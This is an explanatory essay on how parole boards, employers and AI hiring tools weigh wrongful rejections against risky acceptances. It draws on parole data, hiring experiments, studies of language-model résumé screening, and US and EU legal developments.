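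The board released 22% of white applicants, 19% of Hispanic applicants and 18% of Black applicants. According to Laqueur and Copus, it could have eliminated these gaps and still increased releases by almost as much as the table shows. The board could have improved on several aims at once because its decisions were so far from the best available. An agency that already selected well by risk would face the harder trade-offs that Corbett-Davies and colleagues found in Broward County.

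### When staff override a score

New York's parole board often went against its risk scores. Laqueur and Copus cite a Vera Institute of Justice review of 168 hearings in which the board denied parole, which found that most of the prisoners had low-risk COMPAS scores. Since 2016, regulations have required the board to explain in writing any denial that departs from the score. Its release rate rose to 31% in 2017 and 43% in 2018, but the governor also appointed six new commissioners in 2017, so the rule may not have caused the increase.

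Georgia uses a score from 1 to 10 to recommend how closely to supervise someone on parole after release. The recommendation is standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialized supervision for 9 and 10. Parole officers can override it. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 people with scores next to one of these boundaries who left prison on parole between 2013 and 2015. Powell works for the state agency that supervises them.

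| Officer's decision | Share of cases | White | Average past arrests for violence | New arrest within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the score | 74% | 43% | 0.92 | 62% |
| Chose stricter supervision | 15% | 35% | 1.32 | 55% |
| Chose lighter supervision | 11% | 42% | 0.98 | 63% |

Directly comparing the figures in the last column would be misleading because officers chose whom to treat differently. Assamidanov and Powell therefore used the random assignment of parolees to officers, some of whom override the score more than others. They conclude that stricter supervision reduced new arrests, while lighter supervision had no significant effect.

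The finding about lighter supervision is more relevant to unwarranted harm. If an officer can relax a person's supervision without an increase in crime, the level based on the score was needlessly strict, though a non-significant result does not rule out a small increase. But officers made the rules stricter more often than they relaxed them, and a larger share of the people they treated more strictly were Black. These people also had more arrests for violence and had served longer sentences, so the table does not show that race caused the difference.

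These were decisions about supervision. A parole board that overrides a score to keep someone in prison does much more harm, and it would need to show that its reasons predict failure. Georgia's officers may have known something useful that the score left out, but New York's commissioners had more information than the model and still did little better than a lottery at avoiding arrests.

### Louisiana's bar on parole hearings

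Louisiana's parole board can still refuse a prisoner whom the risk-assessment tool TIGER rates as low risk, but it can't hear a prisoner with a moderate or high rating. Seven national experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to rule out large groups of prisoners automatically. From 2018 until the law imposing this restriction took effect in August 2024, the board treated TIGER as one factor among many. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on the board, said that when prisoners had a moderate rating, he looked more at what they had accomplished.

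In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the board had paroled 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's two years in office, compared with 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. If the board had kept granting parole at its earlier rate, it would have paroled about 343 people in those 714 hearings. The drop in hearings accounts for roughly three-quarters of the fall in paroles, and a lower grant rate accounts for the rest.

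TIGER is only one reason for the fall in hearings. The 2024 laws also require three years without a disciplinary offence, up from one. Between August and mid-December 2024, the board canceled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores, but that count leaves out prisoners who never got a hearing date.

The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports 71 grants in 343 cases in 2024 and 114 in 391 in 2025. (Its total is slightly higher than ProPublica's count of hearings.) The board says the 2024 laws only partly explain the decline, because people convicted of violent crimes now make up more than 55% of prisoners, up from about 43% in 2012. That change took 13 years, so it cannot explain much of a 78% drop over two years. An earlier reform had also temporarily increased the number of people eligible for parole, and hearings were already declining after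 2020.

The lower success rate partly reflects a rule that every member of the panel must agree. Suppose each of three members has a 70% chance of voting for release, independently of the others. A majority would then release the prisoner 78% of the time, but all three would agree only 34% of the time. This makes unwarranted grants rarer and unwarranted denials more common, just as a stricter threshold would. Ray Soileau, who was serving 14 years for punching his mother and fighting the police who came to arrest him, had the support of his mother, the local assistant police chief and four of five board members. The fifth refused, and he must wait five years to apply again. (His case would have needed a unanimous vote even under the old law, because he had assaulted an officer, but the wait would have been two years.)

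Louisiana has never stated a cost ratio for its parole forecasts. The law refers to a "low-risk" rating, not a probability, so nobody can work out how many unwarranted denials the state will accept to prevent one crime. But some of the costs of a denial are known. Prison costs the state about $37,000 a person each year and parole supervision about $2,200, so each needless year in prison costs taxpayers nearly $35,000 more than parole would, not counting the prisoner's loss.

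The burden probably falls more heavily on Black prisoners, who make up nearly two-thirds of the state's prison population. Megan Stevenson, who helped devise the survey on jail and crime, told ProPublica that TIGER's use of work history counts against people from poor neighborhoods, and that drug convictions count against Black people because of uneven policing. These are good reasons to expect a gap in unwarranted denials, but measuring it would require TIGER's error rates by race. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that taking away a chance of parole that was part of the original sentence appears to violate the Constitution, which forbids states to make a sentence harsher after the crime.

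Many prisoners who cannot get a hearing because of their score will still leave prison early, since other laws require their release once they have earned enough credit for good behavior. A moderate or high rating therefore only delays their release. In 2025, the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole began reviewing these prisoners' risks and needs to decide whether particular conditions of supervision would help them after release. The board is again using risk information to plan support, as TIGER's developers intended.

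## The cost of wrongly rejecting job applicants

Researchers could count some of New York's unwarranted parole denials because many of the men the board refused later left prison anyway, but a rejected job applicant disappears from the employer's records. The employer therefore doesn't find out when it has rejected someone who would have stayed for ten years. If it hires someone who steals or quits within a week, however, the loss shows up in its accounts and a manager may have to explain the decision.

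An employer that wrongly rejects a good applicant loses little, while the applicant loses the job. At the retailer that Autor and Scarborough studied, about 11 people applied for each job, so a store that overlooked one good applicant could usually hire another who was nearly as good.

The law adds to this imbalance. As Bushway explains, American courts can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring if an employee does harm that was "reasonably foreseeable", and a criminal record can make the harm foreseeable. Most of the harm from an unwarranted denial falls on people other than the employer, including the victims if a rejected applicant turns to crime for lack of legitimate income. The employer bears some of the harm through discrimination suits and labor shortages. An employer with these incentives will reject applicants in a recession whom it would hire in a boom, although they are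 no riskier.

A company that sells hiring tests gets similarly incomplete feedback. Its customers see how the people they hired turned out, so they will complain about bad hires but not about good applicants the test led them to reject.

### The ratio behind a prison-record screen

Some employers reject anyone who has been to prison. Bushway calculated how bad a dangerous hire would have to be, relative to an unwarranted denial, to justify that rule. He chose murder as the harm because it has the best data, and the Chicago area in 2008 as the labor market:

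1. The area had about 5.17 million people aged 15 to 64. Nationally, 2.7% of adults had been in prison, which would mean 139,696 people in Chicago.
2. About 584 people in the area killed someone that year. Nationally, 26% of adults charged with murder had served a prison sentence before, which would mean 152 of the killers.
3. A former prisoner's risk of killing someone that year was therefore about 0.11%, ten times the average.
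4. Rejecting all former prisoners would turn away 152 people who would kill someone and 139,544 who would not.

The second number in the last step is 918 times the first. An employer that uses the rule to avoid hiring a killer is therefore acting as if one such hire were at least 918 times as bad as one unwarranted denial. Bushway gives 930 because he rounds differently. He also seems to treat all 584 killers as working age, although he estimates that 85% were. Correcting that would raise the ratio to about 1,080.

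A tenfold increase in risk makes a prison record a strong predictor, but the ratio is still enormous because murder is so rare. Bushway shows the effect with an invented pool of 50 men and 50 women, in which men are four times as likely as women to be dangerous and the employer rejects all the men:

| Share of applicants who are dangerous | Harmless men rejected | Dangerous men rejected | Harmless men rejected for each dangerous one |
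|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42 | 8 | 5.25 |
| 1% | 49.2 | 0.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.1% | 49.92 | 0.08 | 624 |

(For the first row his article gives a ratio of 14, apparently through a slip in arithmetic.)

Bushway thinks that a firm could defend a rule that wrongly rejects 930 applicants for every killer it screens out. If a negligent hiring suit costs $1 million, the rule breaks even when each unwarranted denial costs the employer $1,075, and he suspects that the real cost is lower. If hiring a killer costs the firm only $100,000 on average, because most murders happen away from work, the break-even cost falls to $108. The article misprints this figure as $1.08 and calls it low, but $108 is less clearly low.

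These figures overstate the rule's benefit because they assume that refusing someone a job prevents the killing. If only one in 50 of the killings depended on the killer having the job, there would be about 46,000 unwarranted denials for each killing prevented. Avoiding a $1 million suit would then justify the rule only if each unwarranted denial cost less than $22. Valuing the victim's life at $10 million would raise that limit to about $220, still far less than most people lose when they are denied a job.

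Employers may have more ordinary worries. Bushway cites the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian, who argue that employers treat a record as a sign of unreliability. Unreliability is much more common than murder, so the ratio needed to justify rejection is lower. If 30% of former prisoners and 20% of other applicants would be unreliable, rejecting only the former prisoners makes sense when an unreliable hire is between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as an unwarranted denial. Many employers could accept a ratio in that range. But an employer concerned about punctuality should test the rule against records of punctuality rather than defend it by citing the risk of murder.

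Federal pressure on employers to examine such rules has weakened. On October 28, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, effective immediately. The agency noted that employers do not have to abandon lawful practices they adopted because of the guidance.

### What happens when employers cannot see the record

"Ban the box" laws try to reduce these rejections by delaying when an employer may ask about a criminal record. The name refers to the box that applicants tick on a form to disclose a record. However, hiding a record does not change an applicant's risk, and employers who cannot see records may guess which applicants have one.

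Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for work. Applicants with a criminal record have a 50% chance of failing in the job, and the rest have a 20% chance. 40 people in group A and 10 in group B have a record. The employer rejects anyone whose risk of failing is 30% or more.

| | Good applicants rejected in group A (of 68) | Good applicants rejected in group B (of 77) |
|---|---|---|
| Employer sees the record | 20 | 5 |
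| Employer cannot see it and judges people by their group's average | 68 | 0 |
| Employer cannot see it and treats everyone alike | 0 | 0 |

Group A's average risk is 32% and group B's is 23%, so an employer that judges applicants by their group's average rejects all of A and accepts all of B. Judging applicants by race is illegal, but an employer can infer race from a name or address without leaving much evidence. The 60 members of group A who have no record lose the most, because they can no longer show it.

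For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws there barred job applications from asking about criminal records. They varied the young male applicant's race and whether he had a record. Employers that asked about records were 63% more likely to call an applicant without one. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws took effect and 43% more afterwards.

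In *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (2020), Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen compared places that adopted ban-the-box laws at different times. They estimated that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%.

That second result is less secure. After Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected errors in the coding of the laws, the estimate from the main survey Doleac and Hansen used barely changed, but a larger survey no longer showed a clear effect. Many of the laws also covered only public employers, which makes a large effect on total employment harder to explain. Agan and Starr's experiment is better evidence that employers substitute race for the missing record, although it measured callbacks rather than hires and used fictitious applicants, so it cannot show who would have done well in the job.

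Both studies fit Reich's account of how poor information hurts good applicants. They don't show that employers should reject everyone with a record. Employers could apply her remedy here too by collecting more facts, such as how long ago the offence was and what the person has done since.

### When the number of jobs is fixed

The cost ratio can set a cut-off only if the employer can hire everyone who passes. An employer with ten vacancies and a fixed ranking takes the top ten, however it weighs the two errors. Suppose 100 people apply, and a calibrated score gives 20 of them an 80% chance of doing well, 30 a 60% chance and 50 a 30% chance. About 49 would do well.

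| Cost ratio | Chance of success needed to pass | Applicants who pass | Good applicants who fail the screen | Who gets the ten jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bad hire is three times as bad as an unwarranted denial | 75% | 20 | 33 | Ten people from the 80% group |
| The errors are equally bad | 50% | 50 | 15 | Ten people from the 80% group |
| An unwarranted denial is three times as bad as a bad hire | 25% | 100 | 0 | Ten people from the 80% group |

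About eight of the ten hires do well and two do not, so 41 good applicants are rejected. Even a perfect ranking would reject 39 of them, because there are only ten jobs. A better ranking could have prevented the other two rejections, one for each bad hire, but changing the cost ratio could not.

The one exception is when hiring a bad worker is more than four times as bad as rejecting a good one. The employer should then leave the jobs empty, because even its best applicants have a one-in-five chance of failing.

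A limited number of jobs also changes what a fairness rule can do. *Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) treats favorable decisions as a limited supply. Once an employer has filled every job, it can hire more people from one group only by hiring fewer from another. Goethals and colleagues prove that an employer minimizing harm to the worst-off group will then equalize harm between groups, because it can keep moving jobs from a better-off group until no gap is left. The proof assumes that a group's harm falls whenever more of its members get jobs.

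Goethals and colleagues also found that equalizing groups usually lowers performance only slightly when very few people are selected, but this depends on the measure. If 500 of 1,000 applicants would do well and there are ten jobs, the best possible choice hires 2% of the good applicants and the worst hires none. The difference is only two percentage points, yet under the worst choice all ten new workers fail. An employer would care much more about precision, here the share of hires who do well, and Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that it can change sharply at low selection rates.

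The cost ratio matters again when there is no limit on how many applicants can pass. A delivery platform may accept every driver who passes a background check, and a staffing agency may register everyone who passes its test. A wrongly rejected driver then loses income without anyone else gaining a place.

The cost of wrongly rejecting an applicant also affects how many people a firm should interview. Interviewing an unsuitable applicant wastes only an hour or two of a manager's time. If a wasted interview costs $200 and overlooking a good applicant costs $1,000, the firm should interview anyone with at least a one-in-six chance of doing well, as long as it has jobs to fill. If a failed hire would be four times as bad as a missed one, the firm should require an 80% chance of success when it makes job offers, but not when it chooses whom to interview.

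Using unequal error costs in training can change how a model ranks applicants. But unless the model is too simple for the data, a tenfold penalty for overlooking good workers leaves the order unchanged, so the same ten people get the jobs. Costs that vary between records have a stronger effect. For example, if some past hires left early and others injured customers, assigning a higher cost to the injuries moves applicants who resemble the second group down the list. Li, Raymond and Bergman tested a bonus for applicants whose predicted quality is uncertain, which also changes the order.

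### One model, many employers

An employer's mistake does less harm if the next employer judges the applicant independently. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants, and 1,000 good applicants apply to all ten. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and cut-off, they all reject the same 200 good applicants.

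In both cases, each employer's error rate is 20% and the total number of unwarranted denials is 2,000, so an audit of any one employer would not reveal the difference. But the second case is much more harmful, because a tenth rejection hurts an applicant more than a first. An applicant who still has nine other chances loses a few weeks, but may lose a career if there are none left. A vendor should therefore give unwarranted denials more weight than any single customer would have reason to.

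The damage also depends on how employers use the scores. If ten firms share a ranking, they will all make offers to the same people at the top. Each person can accept only one job, so most of those offers will fail and the firms will move down the list. If the firms share a pass mark instead, they will never return to the people below it.

Evidence from deployed systems suggests that different models often misclassify the same people. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues examined commercial systems for classifying text, images and speech. They repeatedly found people whom every available system misclassified. When one system improved, this mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly.

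Employers that buy screening models from different vendors may still reject many of the same good applicants. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models on public test results and a résumé-screening task. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore reject fewer good applicants, but those they do reject may be more likely to be turned down by other employers too.

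None of this measures how often real employers all reject the same qualified person. To find out, researchers would need to follow applicants across firms, which rarely share applicant records.

### Language models that screen résumés

Many recent experiments test whether a language model prefers applicants from one group. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each, using a method that economists developed for testing real employers. The résumés in each pair have different names, which suggest the applicant's race or sex. The older GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 percentage points, while every model from 2024 or later with complete results on sex either favored women, by up to 5.8 points, or showed no clear gap. Models that favored white-sounding names also tended to favor male names.

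These gaps are differences in selection rates. A gap of 1.92 points would mean that the model wrongly rejected women more often if all the applicants were qualified, but that it wrongly accepted men more often if none were. The experiment shows that the model treats similar résumés unequally, which is a serious fault in either case, but it doesn't show how many qualified applicants it wrongly rejects.

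Even the selection gap can come from how researchers prompt the model. *Beyond the Name* (2026) examined 41,717 paired comparisons and found that when a model must choose one of two applicants, the prompt format and the order of the résumés can produce a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 between groups without any real bias. For example, if a model picks the first of two equal résumés 72% of the time and one group always comes first, the other group's selection rate will be 28%, or 0.39 times as high. Researchers can avoid this by swapping the order and allowing ties.

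The same experiment also tested whether removing identifying details hides an applicant's background. The researchers wrote 620 résumés with identical language skills, so that those skills could not reveal the background. Nine models still inferred it from the remaining text about 76% of the time. They did so every time when the clues were obvious, and differed meaningfully only when the clues were faint. An employer that deletes names from résumés therefore cannot assume that this hides applicants' groups from the model, much as an employer under a ban-the-box law can still guess whether an applicant has a criminal record.

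Fewer experiments come close to measuring the rejection of qualified people. One approach, used in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), is to change how a résumé presents someone without changing the person's competence, and count how often the decision flips. This works without outcome data because if a model accepts one version and rejects the other, one decision must be wrong, whether or not the person is qualified. If 200 of 1,000 pairs flip, at least 200 of the 2,000 decisions, or 10%, are mistakes. The flip rate alone cannot show how many of these mistakes are wrongful rejections, and it misses qualified people whom the model rejects in both versions.

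*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested eight AI platforms for competence as well as bias. Some that seemed unbiased were matching keywords and could not evaluate the applicants. Such a screen might accept equal shares of every group while rejecting qualified applicants who didn't use the expected keywords. Castleman, Shen and colleagues also focus on validity in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026).

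*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), a paper from the hiring-software company Eightfold, compared the company's model with general-purpose language models on about 10,000 real pairs of applicants and jobs. Eightfold's model had an AUC of 0.85, against 0.77 for the best of the others. Given one suitable and one unsuitable applicant, it ranked the unsuitable one higher about 15% of the time, against 23%. Its selection rates were also more equal by race. However, Eightfold was testing its own product, and the language models are now old. AUC also does not measure how many suitable applicants an employer would wrongly reject, which depends on the employer's cut-off.

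### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Like the name experiments, American regulators have mostly compared groups' selection rates. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, contain the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest rate for any group, the agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of disparate impact. The rule doesn't depend on whether the rejected applicants could have done the job.

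Here are two invented employers, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants:

| | Men who would do well | Women who would do well | Men hired | Women hired | Good men rejected | Good women rejected | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 50 | 50 | 40 (38 good) | 40 (20 good) | 24% | 60% | Passes, at 100% |
| Second employer | 60 | 40 | 60 (all good) | 40 (all good) | 0% | 0% | Fails, at 67% |

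The first employer passes even though its screen is much worse at recognizing good female applicants than good male ones, and the second fails even though its screen makes no mistakes. The rule works best as a reason to investigate. It still has a practical advantage, because an employer can calculate selection rates from its own records but cannot observe how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

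The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the steps of a disparate impact case, and the investigation comes in the later ones. First, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

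Evidence of wrongful rejections is relevant to the second and third steps. The first employer would struggle to explain why half of the women it hired did badly, and a test that identified good female workers as reliably as good male workers would serve it better. But an alternative is "equally effective" if it serves the employer's purpose equally well, so an employer can meet the legal standard without giving any weight to applicants' losses.

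The Office of Legal Counsel thinks only irrational or arbitrary practices should fail the second step, which would make that step much easier for employers. It would also require applicants to bring specific evidence of the alternative. Its main concern is that employers afraid of liability will make decisions by race. It cites New Haven, which threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and lost in the Supreme Court in 2009. The danger is real when employers look only at selection rates, since the quickest way to pass the four-fifths rule is to adjust how many people they select from each group. Comparing error rates would give employers a better reason to improve the test, although they could manipulate that comparison too.

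The Justice Department says the office's opinion helps carry out an April 2025 executive order that rejected much of disparate impact liability. The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines themselves. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, and the proposal was with the White House in October. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that employers would lose the accepted method for proving that a test is job-related but would still have to prove it if sued. Courts may continue to use the method. The withdrawal would not bind the other agencies, and some states and cities are adding their own requirements, including bias audits of automated hiring tools.

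A separate proposal could matter more for measuring errors, because it would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis of a hiring test by race, sex and ethnicity. Without those records, nobody can compare selection rates or error rates across these groups. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC also voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the annual reports in which companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by sex, race and job category. Those reports leave out rejected applicants, so they could never be used to identify unwarranted rejections.

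Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, argues in Tech Policy Press that the main question for any screen is whether it measures what the job requires. She warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain. The employer may then be unable to tell whether a rejection was justified, which makes the missing outcome data an even bigger problem.

### Mobley v. Workday

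Many large employers screen applicants with software from Workday, and a lawsuit against the company could show how the law treats a shared model. Derek Mobley, who sued in 2023, alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). The plaintiffs now allege discrimination against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

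In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that she treated Workday's recommendation system as one "unified policy". Workday had objected that its tools could affect people differently at different employers, partly because some tools may be trained on each employer's workforce. Whether the effects do differ is also the main factual question about correlated rejection, and the ruling did not settle it. Workday can object again after both sides exchange evidence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

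Lin also found that differences in the applicants' qualifications did not matter at this stage. The central question is whether the system has a disparate impact on people over 40. The case could therefore show that older applicants receive fewer recommendations without showing how many of them would have done the job well.

On June 22, 2026, Lin let most of the plaintiffs' new claims go ahead. She ruled that California's discrimination law can cover applicants in other states and countries, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters in California. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, according to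 Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

A useful predictor can still produce unwarranted rejections. If people with employment gaps are somewhat more likely to quit, a screen that penalizes gaps may be more accurate overall. But it will also reject people who took a year off for treatment and have since recovered, as Kyle Behm had done before applying to a supermarket. If the model has no data on why applicants stopped working, it has to treat everyone with a gap alike.

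On July 6, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision to allow job applicants' disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Some federal appeals courts have held that the law's disparate impact provision protects only existing employees. If a higher court agreed with them, the age claim could fail regardless of the evidence about the software.

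### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union's AI Act instead regulates hiring software before anyone sues. It classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Vendors will have to manage foreseeable risks, examine their training data for bias, design the system so that people can oversee it, and state its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe how it performs for specific groups. Employers will have to assign competent staff to oversee the system and tell applicants about its use. A rejected applicant may be able to demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

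These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027.

The Act sets no cost ratio and no limit on unwarranted denials. A vendor could report high accuracy for a system that makes nearly all its mistakes by rejecting good applicants. The Act requires vendors to describe performance for specific groups, but it does not clearly require them to report separate error rates for rejecting good applicants and accepting unsuitable ones. An employer could ask for both rates before buying, along with the cut-off at which the vendor measured them, but would still need to know how the vendor estimated the performance of people nobody hired.
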